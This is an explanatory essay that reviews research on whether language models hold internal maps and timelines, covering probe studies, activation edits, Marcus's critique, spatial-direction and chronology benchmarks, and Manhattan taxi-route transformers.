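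The edits worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work. Their effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. One likely reason is that by then attention has carried the date from the title to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. Engels and colleagues found such a transfer at layers 15 to 17 in their weekday experiments. The success rate also depended heavily on the target year, and Modell claims only "some success" in producing the chosen years. The edits hardly reduced the probability that the model would answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

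This is a broader test than Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment with three titles, and it checks for specific years rather than just later or earlier ones. It is good evidence that the directions affect the dates the model gives, but weaker evidence about the curve. In this method, φ(z) is roughly how far a typical work from year z lies from the average activation, so multiplying it by 100 pushes the activation far beyond the curve, in the direction of the target year. The experiment also compares the edits only with unedited runs. Comparing them with equally large edits along an ordinary probe's direction would show whether the curved path was needed.

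### A mesh of reference points, and the word "linear"

The decades and states resemble the coarse reference points in the mesh that Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured. Activations built from such a mesh would still trace a continuous curve or sheet if the strength of each reference point faded smoothly with distance.

The mesh conjecture goes further than the curve by giving certain points a special role and adding finer levels beneath the coarse ones. Modell's results don't establish either addition, because the rotation itself favours localised functions and the functions it produced are no finer than decades and states. The weekday experiments show what special points would look like, with the model responding little to small changes near them and strongly to changes between them.

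Whether "linear" is accurate depends on what it describes. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear because each lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of activation space, and non-linear because that part has more than one dimension. Release years and latitudes are linearly decodable, since a weighted sum of activations predicts them well. The term "linear representation" is defensible if it means only that, but misleading if it suggests that the years lie evenly spaced along one line or that the probe's direction holds everything the model has encoded about them.

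The difference matters when researchers delete a probe's direction to test whether the model needs that direction. If an activation contains the first three cosines, a linear probe can predict the year from it with an R² of 0.998. Deleting the first cosine would reduce the probe's R² to 0.01. But the other two together would still distinguish almost all the years, so a later layer could still use the date by combining them non-linearly.

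## Does this show that language models have a world model?

Gurnee and Tegmark answered yes when they posted their paper in October 2023, but they weakened the claim in the published version. In the first abstract, they asked whether language models learn only "superficial statistics" or "a world model", meaning a coherent model of the process that generates their data, and concluded that the models learn "literal world models". In the published abstract, they replaced "a world model" in the question with "more coherent and grounded representations" and claimed only that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model".

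In the published paper, Gurnee and Tegmark write that representations of space and time are not in themselves a "dynamic causal world model". They conjecture that such a model exists and uses these representations for inference and prediction, but say they don't show this. The caption of their main figure still uses the older phrase, calling the plotted map and timeline "world models" of Llama-2.

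The new wording is easier to defend, partly because so many things can count as an ingredient. Barenholtz found that a probe can also recover rough coordinates from static word vectors, so by this standard a fixed table of word associations has ingredients of a world model too.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of language models, responded to the first version in a blog post that October. He had little doubt about the results, but he objected that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". Dallas and Austin appear in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes, so a system can pick up some geography without having a map. He pointed out that researchers had shown this in 2009 and 2017 with much simpler methods.

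His most memorable example was the plotted map, which put dozens of cities in the Atlantic. He also quoted Ernie Davis, his co-author on an earlier book, who proposed asking the model how far one of the misplaced cities is from a correctly placed one. Davis bet that the answer would not match the city's misplaced position, and he would take that as evidence that the model doesn't use the map.

The best reply on this point is that the cities in the Atlantic are predictions of the probe. Suppose the activation for "Boston" is an equal mixture of the activations for the town in Lincolnshire, at longitude 0, and the city in Massachusetts, at 71 degrees west. A linear probe that places both correctly would put the mixture at about 36 degrees west, in the middle of the ocean. Someone who can't tell which Boston a letter came from doesn't think it came from the sea. Davis's test has the same problem,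 because the model might give the right distance by using information that the probe had blurred. (Davis also complained that the map's longitude doesn't wrap around, but that too was a choice the researchers made when they fitted the probe.)

Marcus also doubted that language models did any better than the older methods. For places, Llama-2 does do better, with much smaller typical errors than the static vectors in Barenholtz's later baseline.

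Marcus's central objection is harder to answer, because "causal" has two meanings. Interpretability researchers call a direction causal if changing it changes the model's output, and intervention studies provide some evidence of this, mainly for dates. Marcus wants a causal representation to support reliable conclusions about new questions. He asks, for example, whether a model could read an invented map and work out if a traveller between two kingdoms must cross a third, or say how many white bishops remain after 37 moves of a chess game. A direction could change the year in an answer without supporting such conclusions.

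### What people mean by the term

According to Marcus, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said at the time that the answer depends on what "model" means. People use the word in at least three ways, and different evidence is relevant to each.

In the least demanding sense, a world model is a set of stored facts arranged to match the world. An atlas is a world model in this sense, whether or not anyone uses it. The probes and holdout tests give evidence of such an arrangement across countries and centuries, but it is much weaker within a country and almost absent within a century.

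A stronger sense of "world model" requires the system to make inferences from the layout. A model that stores the positions of San Diego and Reno should be able to work out the direction between them without having read it. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* contrasts two views. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that language models learn a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world, while the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati attributes their success to "approximate retrieval" from memorised text. The dispute is about whether the representation is usable, which probe scores can't settle. The model's answers to questions it can't simply look up are better evidence.

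In the most demanding sense, a world model is a simulator. Quanta Magazine compares it to a computational snow globe that an AI system can consult to evaluate a decision before acting on it. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus gives the example of a video game, which tracks entities and their locations, properties and motions. The 2023 study provides almost no evidence about world models in this sense, because its six lists contain fixed facts, such as the location of Mont Blanc and the year Cleopatra died, which give a model nothing to simulate.

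### Asking for a direction

Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) ran the most relevant test of inference in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2, at the size that had given the best probe scores, 14 questions about the direction from one city to another. The models chose among north-east, north-west, south-east and south-west, and each answered every question ten times.

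For seven of the questions, the positions of the states, countries or continents suggest the wrong answer. Reno is north-west of San Diego, for example, although Nevada is mostly east of California. Llama-2 was right 7.1% of the time on these seven questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and 88.6% of the time on the other seven. GPT-4 scored 32.9% on the first group and 85.7% on the second.

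One would expect this pattern if the models used membership features instead of coordinates. Fulman and colleagues also report that the models could give accurate coordinates when prompted but didn't seem to use them. For example, GPT-4 printed the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto but got the direction wrong.

However, the result is weaker evidence against an internal map than it seems, because humans make the same mistake. In a 1978 experiment by Stevens and Coupe, most people in San Diego wrongly thought that Reno was to the north-east, but this doesn't mean they had no knowledge of geography.

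The misleading questions also depend on small differences in location. Toronto is less than 2 degrees of latitude south of Portland. If the latitudes of American places have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the best probe's R² of 0.864 leaves a typical error of 1.8 degrees. A model that relied on coordinates this imprecise would often get the order of the two cities wrong too.

The marking scheme is also questionable. Fulman and colleagues compared latitudes, so they counted Toronto as south-east of Portland, but on a globe the shortest route from Portland to Toronto starts north-east. The same problem affects two other misleading questions, one on Rome and Philadelphia and one on Monaco and Chicago, which no model answered correctly. The Reno question doesn't have this problem, so it is still a good example of a model answering from a city's state instead of the city's own position.

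### Separating the arithmetic from the geography

A model that gives the wrong direction may lack the coordinates, be unable to calculate with them, or simply not do the calculation. *GPSBench* helps separate these possibilities because about half of its tasks supply the coordinates and require only geometry. On these tasks, the score for a numerical answer is 100% minus the average percentage error.

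GPT-5.1, released in 2025, scored 99.9% on both distance and bearing when it had the coordinates, so for at least one model, calculating a distance is not the obstacle. It averaged 84.4% over all nine geometry tasks and 72.0% on the eight tasks that required knowledge of real places. Most of the 14 models did worse on geometry than on real places, with averages of 57.8% and 67.7%. *GPSBench* concludes that the two abilities are partly independent.

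Some errors arose because a model never did the calculation. Given a list of towns that included Rye in Australia, one model treated Rye as the English town and picked the wrong outlier. This resembles the uncertainty about Boston, except that here the model chose the more famous place.

*TurnBack* (2025) asked models to reverse a described route, found that they did poorly, and attributed this to a "fundamental architectural deficit". It partly blames tokenizers, which split a coordinate such as 52.5167 into "52", ".", "516" and "7", for breaking the link between the number and its representation. GPT-5.1's near-perfect distances are evidence against tokenization as a general explanation, since GPT-5.1 also receives coordinates as tokens.

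Smaller models sometimes ignore coordinates given in the prompt. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), models answered questions about venues in a town from data that included their coordinates. Qwen3 4B reasoned that two venues could not be north or south of each other because both were in the "east" area. Mistral Small 24B gave the distance between a hotel and a restaurant as 1.5 miles when it was about 600 metres. The first error shows that a model may fall back on a regional label even when it has coordinates. Both errors are failures to use information in the prompt, so they don't show what the models have stored.

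A failure can also depend on the wording of one kind of question. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025) tested models with questions about invented scenes with roads, lakes and coasts, built from six templates. GPT-4.5 got every question right on five templates and every question wrong on the other. On that template, 91% of its answers were off by 90 degrees and matched the direction of the road. An average over all six would not show that the model could do most of the task perfectly.

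### Putting events in order

*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) asked a model to sort lists of 20th-century events chronologically, with 20 trials for each list length. The model consistently ordered two events correctly, but it ordered five correctly only about half the time and almost never sorted the longer lists without a mistake.

The drop looks dramatic partly because a single mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. If each pair of neighbouring events had an 84% chance of being in the right order, independently of the others, a list of five would be perfect about 50% of the time (0.84⁴) and a list of 20 about 4% of the time (0.84¹⁹). A model could therefore get nearly every long list wrong while ordering pairs just as accurately. A rank correlation such as Kendall's τ, which the study also reports, is more informative because it depends on how many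 pairs are in the right order.

Lists did as well or better when centuries separated the events. This fits the probe results, where the median error for year of death was about a century for the smallest Llama-2. A timeline that accurate could separate Cleopatra from Dante but not two people who died in the same decade. Labels for periods would produce the same result, as would training on more texts that state which of two distant events came first.

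None of these studies probed the activations of the models that answered the questions, so they can't show whether the models answered as well as their activations would allow. A direct comparison would require decoding the position or date of each place or event from a model's activations with a probe, and asking the same model about pairs of those places or events. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for distance, direction or chronology.

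### Describing places that were missing from training

Researchers can also test for more than recall by withholding part of a city from the training data. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chen Chu and four colleagues distinguish memory (recovering what the training data contained about a location) from generalisation to areas it did not cover.

The data came from Airbnb listings, in which hosts describe a property's surroundings with phrases such as "five-minute walk from the beach". The dataset has 226,250 such descriptions for Los Angeles and 220,183 for London, each with its coordinates. Each city was divided into squares, about half a kilometre across in Los Angeles and a little over a kilometre in London, and a random fifth of the squares were withheld. The models had to write a description for a given location.

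Chu and colleagues trained three open models on the remaining squares, supplying the location in several ways. The table shows the results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The scores measure how close in meaning the generated descriptions are to those the hosts wrote. "Continuous encoding" replaces the written coordinates with a list of 144 numbers that vary smoothly with location.

| Source of the description | Los Angeles, seen | Los Angeles, unseen | London, seen | London, unseen |
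|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training description | 0.441 | – | 0.466 | – |
| Model before this training | 0.405 | – | 0.416 | – |
| Four nearest training locations | – | 0.521 | – | 0.531 |
| Trained, label of a grid square | 0.513 | 0.492 | 0.545 | 0.508 |
| Trained, coordinates as text | 0.558 | 0.533 | 0.566 | 0.552 |
| Trained, continuous encoding | 0.556 | 0.552 | 0.573 | 0.561 |

Before training on the listings, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B did worse than training descriptions drawn at random, while Gemma-4-12B did slightly better on most measures. Chu and colleagues infer that the models contained limited knowledge of the two cities before this training. That is plausible, given how badly the 2023 probes did within New York, but the models may also have lost points for style, because the random descriptions were written like Airbnb listings and the models hadn't yet been trained to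 write that way. The models also received only coordinates, so a model that did badly on this test might still describe Santa Monica well if given its name.

After training, the models beat the nearest-neighbour baseline in unseen areas, except when they were given only a grid square's label, which doesn't indicate where the square is. This suggests they had learned more than how to copy the closest listings, but the margin is modest. Measured from the score of random descriptions, copying the neighbours gives about 70% of the improvement that the best version of gpt-oss-20b does. For the other two models, switching from written coordinates to the continuous encoding raised the score by less than 0.01.

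Chu and colleagues also grouped the models' activations for different locations into clusters and coloured a map by cluster. With the continuous encoding, the clusters formed connected regions of the city, while in the models without this training they were scattered almost at random.

These layouts come from models trained on location data, so they are not evidence about ordinary language models. The models also received the location as input. When the encoding of that input already varies smoothly across the city, connected clusters could appear just because the smoothness carried over into the later layers. The study shows that a language model can learn to generalise across a city when researchers train it to. The scattered clusters give no sign that it had learned to do so from ordinary text, at least when the input is a pair of coordinates.

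### A faithful map with bad directions

Researchers have studied the gap between representation and behaviour most closely in much simpler models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a sequence of tokens giving an origin, a destination and moves such as "N" or "SW". The models never saw a map, coordinates or ordinary text.

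The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted next moves were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. Vafa and colleagues argue that such measures are too easy. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that chooses columns at random contains no information about the board, but almost all its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

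Vafa and colleagues proposed a stricter test. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both. A model trained on random walks passed in only half of the cases, and one trained on shortest paths passed in 10%. The researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Forcing the shortest-path model off its route on 1% of moves cut its share of valid rides from 99% to 66%, and with detours on half the moves it completed no valid rides. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true map.

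Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and came to a different conclusion. They found a direction in the activations for each intersection and could identify the model's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To check that the model uses these directions, they edited the activation in 200 cases so that it represented a different intersection, also one move from the destination but requiring a different move. The model then chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they substituted a random intersection.

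The model also encoded the streets. When the researchers inserted the representation of an intersection and gave the model a move, the representation that strengthened most was that of the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. This is a limited form of simulation, since the model updates its position in response to an action. The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular representation of the direction to the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal moves but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

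The routes implied a strange map because the model, which in effect has a good map, sometimes loses track of where the taxi is. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap. On long rides that are still far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the model makes a move that would be legal there but isn't legal at the taxi's actual location.

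If this is right, strengthening the signal for the true position should help, and it did. The share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removes about two thirds of the failures. Under heavy detours, success rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. But in the two taxi models trained on shortest paths, with or without noise, fewer than a fifth of the intersections passed the 90% test, so Vafa and colleagues' diagnosis fits them much better.

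The comparison shows that a model's behaviour can differ from what its internal representation would suggest, so for Llama-2 each is only limited evidence about the other. Llama-2's wrong answer about Reno doesn't prove that its activations lack the positions of the two cities, just as an illegal turn didn't prove that the taxi model lacked a map. The same caution applies to Vafa and colleagues' test of language models on seating puzzles. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 solved 77% of the fully specified puzzles but scored only 0.08 out of 1 on accepting the same continuations after equivalent clues. Its answers were inconsistent, but the cause can't be determined from the answers alone.

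The taxi model also doesn't make it more likely that Llama-2 has a faithful map. To predict a taxi's next move, a model has to keep track of the taxi's position in a world with a few thousand intersections and fixed rules, but it seldom has to do anything similar to predict the next word of an article.

Beckmann and colleagues also fitted a ridge probe of the kind used in 2023 to the taxi model's intersection directions. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988, far higher than any score for Llama-2. They showed that intersections and the compass guide the model's route, but they did not show that the model uses the coordinate layout the probe found.
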